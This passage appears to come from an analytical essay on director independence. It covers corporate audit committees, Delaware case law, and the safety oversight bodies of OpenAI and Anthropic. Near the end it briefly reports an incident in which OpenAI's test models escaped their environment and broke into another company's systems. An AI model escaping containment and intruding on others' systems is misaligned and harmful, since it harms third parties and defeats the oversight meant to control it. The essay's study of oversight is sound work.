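Interviews can cover what minutes leave out, such as conversations before a meeting, but people describe their own conduct kindly. Even so, the older interviews were unflattering. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach cite Myles Mace, who concluded in 1971 that boards did not usually ask discerning questions, and Martin Lipton and Jay Lorsch, who reported in 1992 that directors almost always tried to avoid confronting the chief executive. The Israeli minutes fit these accounts, so state ownership is less likely to explain how the Israeli boards behaved.

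After US reforms made nominating committees independent, Clune, Hermanson and colleagues (2014) interviewed 20 committee members for *The Nominating Committee Process* and found that chief executives were often still involved in choosing directors. These members had little reason to exaggerate the chief executive's role, since doing so would make their own committees look less independent. Their account is consistent with the disclosures that Ferri and colleagues examined.

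Beasley, Carcello and colleagues interviewed 42 audit committee members for *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009). Many said they worked hard to monitor the accounts and avoided joining committees that existed only for show. Some of the committee work they described was real checking, but some was closer to ceremony. All the committees had to meet the same legal test of independence, so the test can't explain why some of their work was more thorough.

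## Evidence on audit and safety committees, from studies and court cases

The audit committee, whose members must all be independent under US law, is the closest thing in ordinary companies to an AI safety committee, and researchers have studied it for much longer. It has advantages that a safety committee may lack, since accounting rules define correct accounts and an outside auditor does the detailed checking.

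### Independence and manipulated earnings

Researchers can't see manipulation directly, so they look for profits that a company's cash and circumstances don't explain. The difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations bring in is called its accruals. Most accruals are legitimate. A factory wears out a little every year, for example, which lowers profit without using any cash. April Klein, an accounting researcher at New York University, estimated the normal level for each industry with an equation of this form:

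accruals/A = a(1/A) + b(change in sales/A) + c(plant and equipment/A) + abnormal accruals

A is the company's assets at the end of the previous year. Suppose A is $1,000 million, profit is $90 million and operating cash is $120 million. Accruals are then −3% of assets. If the equation predicts −5% for such a company, its abnormal accruals are +2% of assets, or $20 million of profit without an obvious explanation. Klein ignored the sign because managers sometimes want profits to look lower than they are.

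*Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (Klein, 2002) found smaller abnormal accruals at companies with more independent audit committees and boards. When a company's board or committee became less independent, abnormal accruals rose sharply. The second result is more persuasive because it compares each company with itself over time. However, a company that plans to manipulate its earnings might first remove a director likely to object.

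The draft of the study, Klein (2000), examined 687 large US companies in the early 1990s, before the exchanges required fully independent audit committees. About 87% of the committees had a majority of independent members, but only 43% were entirely independent. Abnormal accruals were larger at companies without an independent majority on the committee, but they were no smaller at companies with entirely independent committees than at the rest.

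The threshold at one half may be partly due to chance. In Klein's simplest comparisons, the relation appeared with a cutoff of 50% but not with 40% or 60%, even though all three cutoffs sort companies with three-member committees the same way. The result for audit committees was stronger once she controlled for company size, debt and other factors. Any study of this kind also depends on its equation for normal accruals. A company that builds up stock before launching a product spends cash without lowering its profit, so it may wrongly appear to be manipulating its accounts.

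The Sarbanes-Oxley Act nevertheless required full independence. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) collected 16 studies on whether this helps. Four measured company performance, and the others mostly measured accounting problems such as abnormal accruals, restatements and fraud.

| What the study found about fully independent audit committees | Number of studies |
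|---|---|
| No improvement | 10 |
| Improvement in one version of the analysis but not in others | 1 |
| Improvement, but with methods that Romano considers unreliable | 3 |
| Improvement, with no such objection | 2 |

Romano concludes that the requirement was unlikely to reduce wrongdoing and argues that companies should be free to opt out. She adds that a few positive results would be expected by chance. If full independence had no effect, 13 sound studies would produce an average of 0.65 false positives at the usual 5% level, so finding two is not striking.

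Counting studies is a crude method, though, because fraud is rare and a study with few cases can easily miss a real effect. Ten such studies might each find nothing significant and still point to a benefit when combined. Romano's survey also compares fully independent committees with those that have only an independent majority. It doesn't show that a committee run by insiders would do as well, and Klein's results suggest that it would not.

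A few of the studies found that financial expertise on the committee mattered more than full independence. Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha found fewer restatements at companies with a financial expert on the committee, but not at those whose committees were more independent. Well-run companies might be better at attracting experts, but when Agrawal and Chadha checked for this, they found no significant relation between operating performance and having an expert. Congress made independence compulsory, but a company without a financial expert only has to disclose that and explain why. Romano points out that the studies would have supported prioritizing expertise instead.

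### Who chooses the committee

A committee of qualified, independent people may still be weak if the chief executive helped choose them. In *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements*, Carcello, Neal and colleagues (2011) tested this by comparing companies where the chief executive took part in selecting directors with companies where the chief executive did not. Independence and financial expertise on the audit committee were associated with fewer restatements mainly in the second group. This could help explain Romano's mixed results, because studies that ignore how members were chosen would average effective committees with ineffective ones.

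Restatements are an ambiguous sign of monitoring. *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees* (Cassell, Myers and colleagues, 2018) instead used misstatements and abnormal accruals, and found that both were higher where more of the audit committee's members were co-opted. The formal independence test would not distinguish co-opted members from the others, because every audit committee member has to pass it.

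As with other research on co-option, the chief executive's long tenure could be the real cause, because it allows more time both for new directors to join the board and for accounting problems to build up. Even so, this is some of the most relevant evidence on co-option, because misstated accounts are closer than pay or dismissals to what an audit committee is supposed to prevent.

Requiring expertise doesn't fully solve the problem either, because experts differ. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts to the audit committee* (Bedford, 2023) cites earlier research in which experts with less experience, lower status or more social ties to the chief executive did less to restrain earnings management. Such experts are less likely to question management or to side with the auditor in a dispute. Bedford found that powerful chief executives still influence which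 experts join and chair audit committees. A company can therefore meet both the independence and expertise requirements with the directors least likely to challenge management.

### When committees do more of the board's work

Giving a task to a committee of outsiders keeps executives out of the decision, but it may also deprive the committee of what the executives know. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2015) measures how much work US boards gave to committees from 1996 to 2010. It counts one place for each director at each meeting. For example, a board of ten that meets seven times a year has 70 places. If its four-member audit committee meets eight times, and its three-member pay and nominating committees meet six and four times, the committees add 62 places (32 + 18 + 12), which is 47% of the board's total activity of 132 places.

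That was also the actual average after the 2002 reforms, up from 36% before them. The share reached 52% at S&P 1500 companies. The published version, *Death by committee?* (2021), counts only committees made up entirely of outside directors. Their share of all director meetings rose from 25% in 1996 to 45% in 2010.

The researchers' worry comes from a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, actual control over the decision. An executive who sits on a committee can be open with the other members because he or she has a vote. One who attends only as a guest can influence the decision only through what he or she tells the members, and so has a reason to be selective. Adams and Ferreira made a similar argument about friendly boards, but here the problem comes from the committee's structure, even if its members are friendly.

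To test whether outside directors knew less, Adams and her co-authors studied directors' personal purchases of company shares. Where outsider-only committees did more of the work, investors reacted less favorably to outside directors' purchases, and the shares those directors bought performed worse over the following months. In a 2016 draft of *Death by Committee?*, the market reaction over the two days from disclosure was 0.36% lower for a one-standard-deviation increase in delegation to these committees. Insiders' purchases showed the opposite pattern, which makes the finding more convincing because a general decline in the company's prospects should have affected both groups.

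The effects on company value are less certain. The researchers' summary of *Death by Committee?* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the activity of outsider-only committees lowered the market's reaction to the company's acquisitions by 0.72%. An increase like the one around the reforms lowered Tobin's q by 2.49% when they measured activity by meetings, but by only 0.45% when they used the committees' stated responsibilities. The 2016 draft had reported 4.1%. All the estimates are negative, but their size evidently depends heavily on the method.

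Low company value may also lead to more committee meetings, for instance because companies in trouble need to investigate their accounts. The 2015 draft partly answers this concern. It found that boards met more often after poor share returns, but the proportion of their work done in committees did not change. *Board executive committees, board decisions, and firm value* (Vafeas and Vlittis, 2019) examined executive committees, a different kind of committee with broad powers. It found that companies with one were worth less, and attributes this partly to the cost of keeping information within a small group.

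The 2016 draft also reports that the number of committee meetings rose from about 11 a year to about 20, almost equally at companies that already complied with the new rules and companies that did not. Difference-in-differences studies of the rule changes compare these two groups, so they would miss any good or harm from the extra committee work.

These findings don't show that the reforms were a mistake. Adams and her co-authors say that regulators may have to accept somewhat lower company values in return for fewer corporate failures, and a safety regulator might gladly accept that tradeoff. The finding about share purchases is harder to dismiss, because a committee is less able to spot danger when executives tell it less, whatever happens to the share price.

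### Independent boards and workplace injuries

Workplace injuries are closer to the kind of harm a safety committee exists to prevent than profits or share prices are. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a difference-in-differences study of injuries before and after the stock exchanges required boards to have a majority of independent directors.

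After the change, the rate of injuries and illnesses at the affected companies fell by about 9% of the sample average, relative to the others. The chance that one of their workplaces would violate federal safety standards fell by 17% of its average. Making the audit committee fully independent also had a large effect. Audit committees mainly check accounts, but some also oversee legal compliance and risk, which could explain the effect.

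The affected companies spent more on safety relative to their size and more often tied the chief executive's pay to safety targets. Guo and Wang think managers had been spending less on safety than was best for shareholders, and that independent directors corrected this to protect their own reputations. Consistent with this, the improvement was greater where labor lawsuits were more likely and press coverage was heavier. It was smaller where unions were strong, presumably because unions were already insisting on safety.

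The improvement was also concentrated at companies with many long-term investors who favored good treatment of employees. Shareholders elect directors, and the independent directors seem to have protected workers where the largest shareholders wanted them to. The study is therefore weaker evidence about other boards.

Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say* reports that the sample covered 1996 to 2008. Only 88 of the 377 companies had to change their boards, but those 88 had nearly 1,600 workplaces. Before the rules, they had almost 4.4 more injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers than the other companies. Such a large gap makes the two groups hard to compare. If one group started with 10 injuries per 100 workers and the other with 6, and better machinery cut injuries by a tenth everywhere, the first group would improve by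 1.0 and the second by 0.6. A researcher could mistake the difference of 0.4 for an effect of the new directors.

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, presented at an accounting conference in January 2022, used the same reforms but found that injuries increased at companies that moved to independent boards. These companies also became less likely to reward executives for safety. Both findings contradict Guo and Wang. The suggested reason is that outside directors may focus on short-term profits because those are what they can see. Guo and Wang describe their data and supporting tests in more detail, so their result deserves more weight, but the direction of the effect is not settled.

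There is even less evidence on committees with a duty close to safety. Bentley, Farr-Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders*, studied the 200 largest companies on the Australian stock exchange from 2009 to 2021. Three features were associated with a stronger commitment to health and safety and with better safety outcomes: a board committee for social responsibility, executive pay that depended partly on safety, and a higher proportion of independent directors. The study is exploratory and can't separate cause from effect. A company that already cares about safety will be quicker to set up a social responsibility committee, and one whose managers dislike bad news may record fewer accidents.

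Two other sources suggest that independence is only part of what matters. Roddel (2025) describes University of Notre Dame research on 266 companies, which found fewer workplace accidents at companies with more women on their boards, especially where the women held important committee positions, so authority on the board apparently mattered more than a seat alone. Lloyd's Register Foundation's evidence review *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) links overconfidence and a focus on short-term results among senior managers to more injuries. A board could therefore do a good deal for safety by choosing a chief executive without those traits.

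Workplace injuries are frequent, and companies have to record them, so directors can see whether the rate is rising. The failures that most concern AI developers may happen without a similar series of small warnings. The best available records of rare disasters come from lawsuits.

### How judges have treated universities and friendships

Delaware's courts examine directors' independence closely because many large US companies are incorporated there and because shareholder lawsuits often require it. When directors harm a company, the claim against them belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must usually show that too many of the directors could not make that decision impartially. Judges therefore consider particular friendships and debts, which researchers doing statistical studies can only guess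 at from directors' biographies.

These cases are a very unrepresentative sample. Shareholders' lawyers choose companies where the losses were large and the records look bad, and nobody has a reason to sue a board that quietly stopped a dangerous product. Many rulings also come before any trial, when the judge must assume that the shareholder's factual allegations are true, and the parties often settle afterwards. The opinions can show how a formally independent board might fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often boards fail.

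In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), shareholders accused the software company's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling shares when they knew that results would disappoint. Oracle appointed a special committee of two new directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. After a long investigation, they recommended dropping the case.

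The judge, Leo Strine, refused to accept the committee's recommendation because its two members had links to the accused. One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had once taught a member of the committee. Another was a major donor to the university, as were organizations linked to him. Ellison had given it money through a foundation and had discussed giving much more. Neither committee member depended on any of these people for a living. But Strine thought most people in their position would find it hard to accuse a colleague or a benefactor of insider trading, and he criticized the idea that only money can bias a director.

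He did not find that the professors had acted dishonestly. The conflict of interest made the committee's judgment less trustworthy, but its conclusion about the claims held up when he ruled for the accused directors on the evidence in 2004.

In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a shareholder argued that several directors of Martha Stewart's media company were too close to her to consider suing her. Stewart controlled about 94% of the votes. The allegations about one director, Darla Moore, included a long friendship with Stewart and attendance at the same wedding reception. The Delaware Supreme Court decided that these allegations were not enough. It asked whether a director would be more willing to risk her reputation than the relationship, and it held that moving in the same social circles does not by itself support that conclusion.

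The Oracle and Stewart cases differed in who had to prove what, so they do not show that ties to a university matter more than a friendship. Oracle's committee had to prove its own independence, and the shareholders could question its members and obtain documents. In the Stewart case, the shareholder had to cast doubt on the directors' independence at the start, with little access to evidence. Both cases might have come out the other way if the burdens had been reversed. An organization that asks candidates to show that they are independent will therefore reject some people it would accept if objectors had to prove that they were not.

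The court later accepted stronger combinations of ties as grounds to doubt a director's independence. In *Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez* (2015), a director had been the chairman's friend for about fifty years and earned his living at a company over which the chairman had influence. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a director and her husband owned an airplane with the former chief executive, and the court thought that people rarely do this unless they are very close. No exchange's independence rules mention shared ownership of an airplane, and it would be hard to write a list that anticipated every such tie.

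### Boards that had no system for safety

The duty most relevant to safety comes from a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders rarely win claims that directors breached this duty, because they have to show bad faith and not just a poor system.

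A shareholder's suit against the directors got past the first stage in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. The shareholder had obtained the board's minutes, and their omissions were the most important evidence. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received a series of warnings from inspections and tests, but the minutes gave no sign that these had reached the directors.

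The company replied that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers had discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this defense. Managers can run a safety program without the board learning whether it works, and food safety is the most important risk for a company that makes only ice cream.

The court also considered the independence of W.J. Rankin, a former executive who had worked at the company for 28 years. The family that ran the company had supported his career and helped to raise money for a local college, which named a building after him. Rankin had once voted against the chief executive, on whether the same person should also chair the board. The court still doubted that Rankin could be impartial about suing the chief executive, because a lawsuit is much more personal than that vote. Gratitude like this can easily outlast the three years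 that NYSE's rule on past employment covers.

Boeing's case is more troubling for anyone who relies on formal independence, because its chief executive was the only executive on the board. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue their claim that the directors had failed to oversee safety.

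The complaint, which drew on many internal documents, alleged that no board committee was responsible for the safety of the aircraft. The audit committee dealt mostly with financial and similar risks. The board did not regularly discuss safety, and managers reported on it when they chose to. After the first crash, the directors allegedly treated the matter mainly as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe.

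The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid, so no trial tested the allegations. If the allegations were right, the directors' lack of business or family ties did little good, because the board had no regular way to get the information it needed. Faleye's worry about boards with only one insider fits this case well. So does the finding about outsider-only committees, except that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety until the company created one in 2019, after the second crash.

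### Delaware's 2025 statute

Delaware's judges had long treated the exchanges' independence tests as useful but not decisive. Failing a test counted against a director, but a judge could still look at the whole relationship if the director passed. In the airplane case, the court gave considerable weight to the fact that the company itself had not classed two other directors as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

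Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, moved Delaware law closer to the stock exchanges' approach to independence. It deals mainly with transactions in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest. If the board of a listed company has determined that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, courts must presume that the director is disinterested, provided that he or she is not a party to the transaction. When the other side is a controlling shareholder, the board must also apply the criteria to the director's relationship with that shareholder. Only "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship can overcome this "heightened" presumption.

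Under the law, nomination by a person with an interest in the transaction is also not, by itself, evidence that a director lacks independence. This is hard to reconcile with what Carcello and Cassell and their co-authors found about audit committees. But those findings are averages, and a judge has to decide about one person. A rule that treated every such nominee as compromised would be wrong about many of them.

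Supporters of the law made the usual argument for a bright-line test, that it would let companies predict which directors a court would accept. Critics thought the law protected controlling shareholders. It still leaves some room for judgment, because its definition of a material relationship includes ties other than family and money that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity. A very close friendship could still count.

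Another part of the statute limits which company records shareholders can inspect before they sue. They can generally see formal documents, such as minutes and the papers given to the board, but emails are harder to get. A case like the one against Blue Bell would probably survive this change, because it depended on what the minutes didn't contain. A case would be harder to bring if the minutes recorded a brief discussion of safety and only the emails showed that nobody took it seriously.

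The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the statute in 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. A shareholder challenging a company's purchase from its controlling shareholder argued that the legislature could not take away the Court of Chancery's traditional power to grant a remedy in such cases, or apply the new rules to transactions made before the law passed. The court rejected both arguments. Its decision confirms that a legislature may give the exchanges' tests this much weight, but the court did not decide how close a friendship or how large a debt of gratitude would overcome the presumption.

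## How independent the safety overseers of AI companies are

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given people outside management some power over the company. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can stop the release of a model. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the board. The public rules on who may hold these positions are short, and outsiders know little about how the overseers have used their power.

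### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI created its safety committee in May 2024, six of its nine members were the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees (OpenAI, 2024). The other three were outside directors Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat.

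Altman left the committee that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI described the new version as "an independent Board oversight committee" but did not define "independent". Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. The committee, along with the full board, gained the authority to delay a release.

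The powers of OpenAI's safety committee grew again in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who agreed not to object. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the foundation, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In safety and security decisions, committee members and company directors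 must consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' financial interests.

OpenAI's safety committee does not need the company's board to agree with it. This gives it much more power than most outside directors have, since the rest of the board can usually outvote them.

But the committee has to notice a problem and step in. OpenAI judges dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. An internal group gives advice, and the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The foundation is entitled to free help from the company's employees, but if the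 committee relies on them, it depends on the people it oversees.

### Who counts as independent at OpenAI

The foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The agreement with California has no rule on who chooses the foundation's own directors. As a nonprofit, the foundation has no shareholders to elect them, so its sitting directors, who include Altman, presumably choose new ones.

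OpenAI's agreement sets an independence test only for the company's board. A majority of the directors must not be employees or managers and must have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board", which is that same board. The New York Stock Exchange also has boards judge whether their directors are independent, but it adds a list of forbidden ties. OpenAI's agreement specifies only one such tie, current employment, and sets no limits on past jobs or payments.

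Members of the safety committee, which can halt a model, don't have to pass even this test. The only restriction is that the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. The company's audit, pay and nominating committees, by contrast, must consist entirely of independent directors. The agreement wouldn't stop Altman from rejoining the safety committee. The board's 2024 resolution on the committee's powers might, but OpenAI has not published it.

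Not For Private Gain counted ten foundation directors in September 2026, all but Kolter also members of the company's board. It found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. Some of these directors might well pass the stock exchange's independence test. Under that test, a business with $20 billion in revenue could pay OpenAI up to $400 million a year (2% of that revenue) without disqualifying its chief executive.

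Later that month, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. He has only a non-voting observer's seat at the company. His appointment appears to meet a condition described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), that within a year at least two foundation directors must not sit on the company's board. If the committee's membership has otherwise not changed since 2024, three of its five members are still directors of the company.

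Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He would pass the stock exchange's rule on past employment, which covers only three years. A researcher looking for professional ties would probably still count him as Altman's former colleague. His stated views suggest that he will be hard to reassure. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A test based on a list of forbidden ties would not take such views into account. Still, a director can believe that the general risk is high and find each particular release acceptable.

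### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, describes two sources of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, in practice four of the seven. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board.

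The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and receive no part of its profits, only pay for their time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026). This is stricter than the exchanges' standard, which lets independent directors own stock, but it covers only financial ties, not friendship or gratitude. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role might preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

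In July 2026 the trust had four members, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Anthropic lists their experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This criticism is serious because, in research on audit committees, financial expertise sometimes mattered more than full independence. However, the trustees could compensate for their own lack of safety expertise by appointing directors who know more about safety.

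The trust can also lose its majority on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post written before the share sale, loops (2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote the rest. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

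The founders' votes also make Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it can opt out of having a majority of independent directors. The trust's right to fill four seats does not depend on those rules.

It is less clear who would stop a dangerous model. Frazier had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board make that decision. Anthropic's trustees advise the board and the company's leaders and receive advance notice of certain important actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Their main power, however, is over who sits on the board. They have fewer financial ties to Anthropic than several of OpenAI's directors have to OpenAI, but they are further from the decision to release a model.

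### The White House commitments

In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary commitment on advanced AI at the White House. The commitment adds outside audits and board oversight to the companies' internal safety reviews, according to the Korean news report *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* (유, 2026).

It is unconfirmed whether the signed text defines independence for either the directors or the auditors. If it doesn't, each company could decide who qualifies, as OpenAI's board already does for its own members. A definition matters at least as much for the auditors, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can usually replace one that is too critical. For this reason, US law makes the independent audit committee responsible for hiring a listed company's financial auditor.

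### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

The research on co-option suggests that directors who joined under a chief executive are more reluctant to act against that person. This can be checked for one board, OpenAI's, which dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023.

The board had six members. Altman became chief executive in 2019. The table uses the dates usually given for when the other five joined.

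| Director | Position | Joined | What the director did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Outside director | 2018 | Voted to dismiss |
| Tasha McCauley | Outside director | 2018 | Voted to dismiss |
| Helen Toner | Outside director | 2021 | Voted to dismiss |
| Ilya Sutskever | Cofounder and chief scientist | Before 2019 | Voted to dismiss |
| Greg Brockman | Cofounder and president | Before 2019 | Took no part, and resigned in protest |

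Only Toner counts as co-opted, so the board's co-option was one in six, or 0.17, compared with an average of 0.47 in Coles and colleagues' data. By this measure, OpenAI's board was unusually free to act against its chief executive when it did so.

The measure does worse at predicting what each director would do. It suggests that Toner would be reluctant to dismiss Altman and the other four would be willing, which is wrong about Toner and Brockman. Formal independence does slightly better, suggesting that the three outside directors would be willing and the two employees reluctant, which is wrong only about Sutskever. But a guess that all five would vote to dismiss Altman would also have been wrong about only one director, so five people are too few to show that either measure works.

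The board's low co-option score also depends on when the count begins. Altman had co-chaired OpenAI's board since 2015 and could have influenced the choice of directors well before he became chief executive. If the count starts in 2015, all three outside directors are co-opted, and because all three voted to dismiss him, the vote then looks like evidence against the measure.

Altman's dismissal was also unusual because it did not follow poor share returns. OpenAI had no listed shares, and its business was growing fast. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2026) reports that safety concerns were part of the reason, while a later independent review, which Stokel-Walker describes, attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before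 the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Those concerns would not have been visible to anyone who looked at the board during that year.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model helps explain this, because in that model a chief executive's power comes from being hard to replace. The directors were independent enough to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without the staff who supported him. A test of the directors' own ties would not have revealed this limit on their power.

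Directors also need accurate information from the people they oversee. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board. This is one witness's account, but if a senior executive could be misinformed about a safety review, a part-time director could be too.

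### Where the co-option measure stops working

Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began in 2021, so the directors chosen by the trust count as co-opted, just as close friends of the founders would. If Amodei left, the company's co-option would fall to zero even if the other directors stayed the same.

When a trust appoints the directors, how close the trustees are to the founders matters more than when the directors joined. The first trustees could feel some loyalty to the founders and pass it on to later trustees and the directors they appoint. However, trustees serve one-year terms and are re-elected by one another, so a trustee who annoys the chief executive has less to fear than an ordinary director might.

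After Christiano's appointment, nine of the eleven members of the OpenAI foundation's board had joined since 2019, a co-option of 0.82. The nine include Taylor, who joined in the settlement that ended the 2023 crisis, and Christiano, who joined when OpenAI had to find a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board. They also include Vélez and Vince, who run two of OpenAI's customers. Altman may have had much more influence over some of these appointments than others, but all nine count equally in the measure.

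### Delays that have become public

The best evidence that OpenAI's committee has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", as Not For Private Gain reports. On many other occasions, the committee's requests for more information had delayed a model. Kolter also said the company had not pushed back.

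These delays show that the committee is not purely ceremonial. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't judge how demanding it is. They also can't work out what share of releases it objected to, because there is no public count of the releases it reviewed. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that the company could easily accept.

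Later in 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence about the committee, since Altman or the safety staff could have made the decision without pressure from it.

The committee's part in OpenAI's most serious known incident is also unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but had advised that there was no need to stop it. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about this at the time, though OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. The models were still in testing, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the break-in.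 The committee's wider authority over how OpenAI develops models could have helped, but only if someone had told its members what was happening.

Nothing comparable to Kolter's testimony seems to be public about Anthropic's board or trust. Outsiders can infer very little from this lack of reports. Suppose a careful committee formally objects to one release in ten, and one in ten of its objections becomes public. Over 20 releases, there is an 82% chance that outsiders will hear of no objections. Someone who initially thought the committee was equally likely to be careful or idle should, after hearing of none, raise the probability that it is idle from 50% to only about 55%. Even that increase may be too large, because managers who expect the committee to object may hold a model back before the committee sees it.

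## What bright-line tests can and cannot do for AI safety committees

An AI developer choosing a safety committee could borrow the stock exchanges' list of forbidden ties, but would have to change it because the exchanges wrote it to protect shareholders. A better list would be worth having, even though it would still let through many people who would not stand up to management.

### The case for a list

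The most obvious conflicts of interest are the easiest to check. Six of the nine members of OpenAI's first safety committee worked for the company, including its chief executive. A rule against current employees would have excluded all six without anyone having to judge their characters. A chief executive who wants a friend on the committee can always argue that the friend is unusually honest, but can't dispute a payroll record showing that the friend is an employee.

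A developer can also apply a list before anything has gone wrong, which matters because it has to choose members before it knows how they will behave. Judges can examine a whole relationship, but only after somebody sues. Hill and Nili (2023) want to replace the current idea of independence, but even they concede in *Independence Reconceived* that ties are "tractable" and that a company can assess them in advance.

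The best evidence for lists of bright-line tests comes from dismissals after the US reforms, which suggest that the new directors were tougher on average than the insiders they replaced. This supports using a list when the alternative is a committee of employees, but it doesn't show that a longer list would work better than a short one.

Gordon (2007), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, defends the rules more broadly. He accepts that independence is a state of mind, but he thinks the rules on relationships created "obvious protections" and that years of campaigning for them changed how directors expected to behave. He also offers three reasons for the weak link between independence and profits. Most researchers compared boards that were already largely independent, where one more independent director may add little. Some of the benefits go to other companies,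 as when more accurate accounts help investors judge a whole industry, so a comparison between companies would miss them. The usual methods might also miss a gain of about 1% at a quarter of US companies, which by his figures would have been worth $30 billion. If he is right, researchers could have missed a benefit, but this is not evidence that there was one.

### Which conflicts the list should cover

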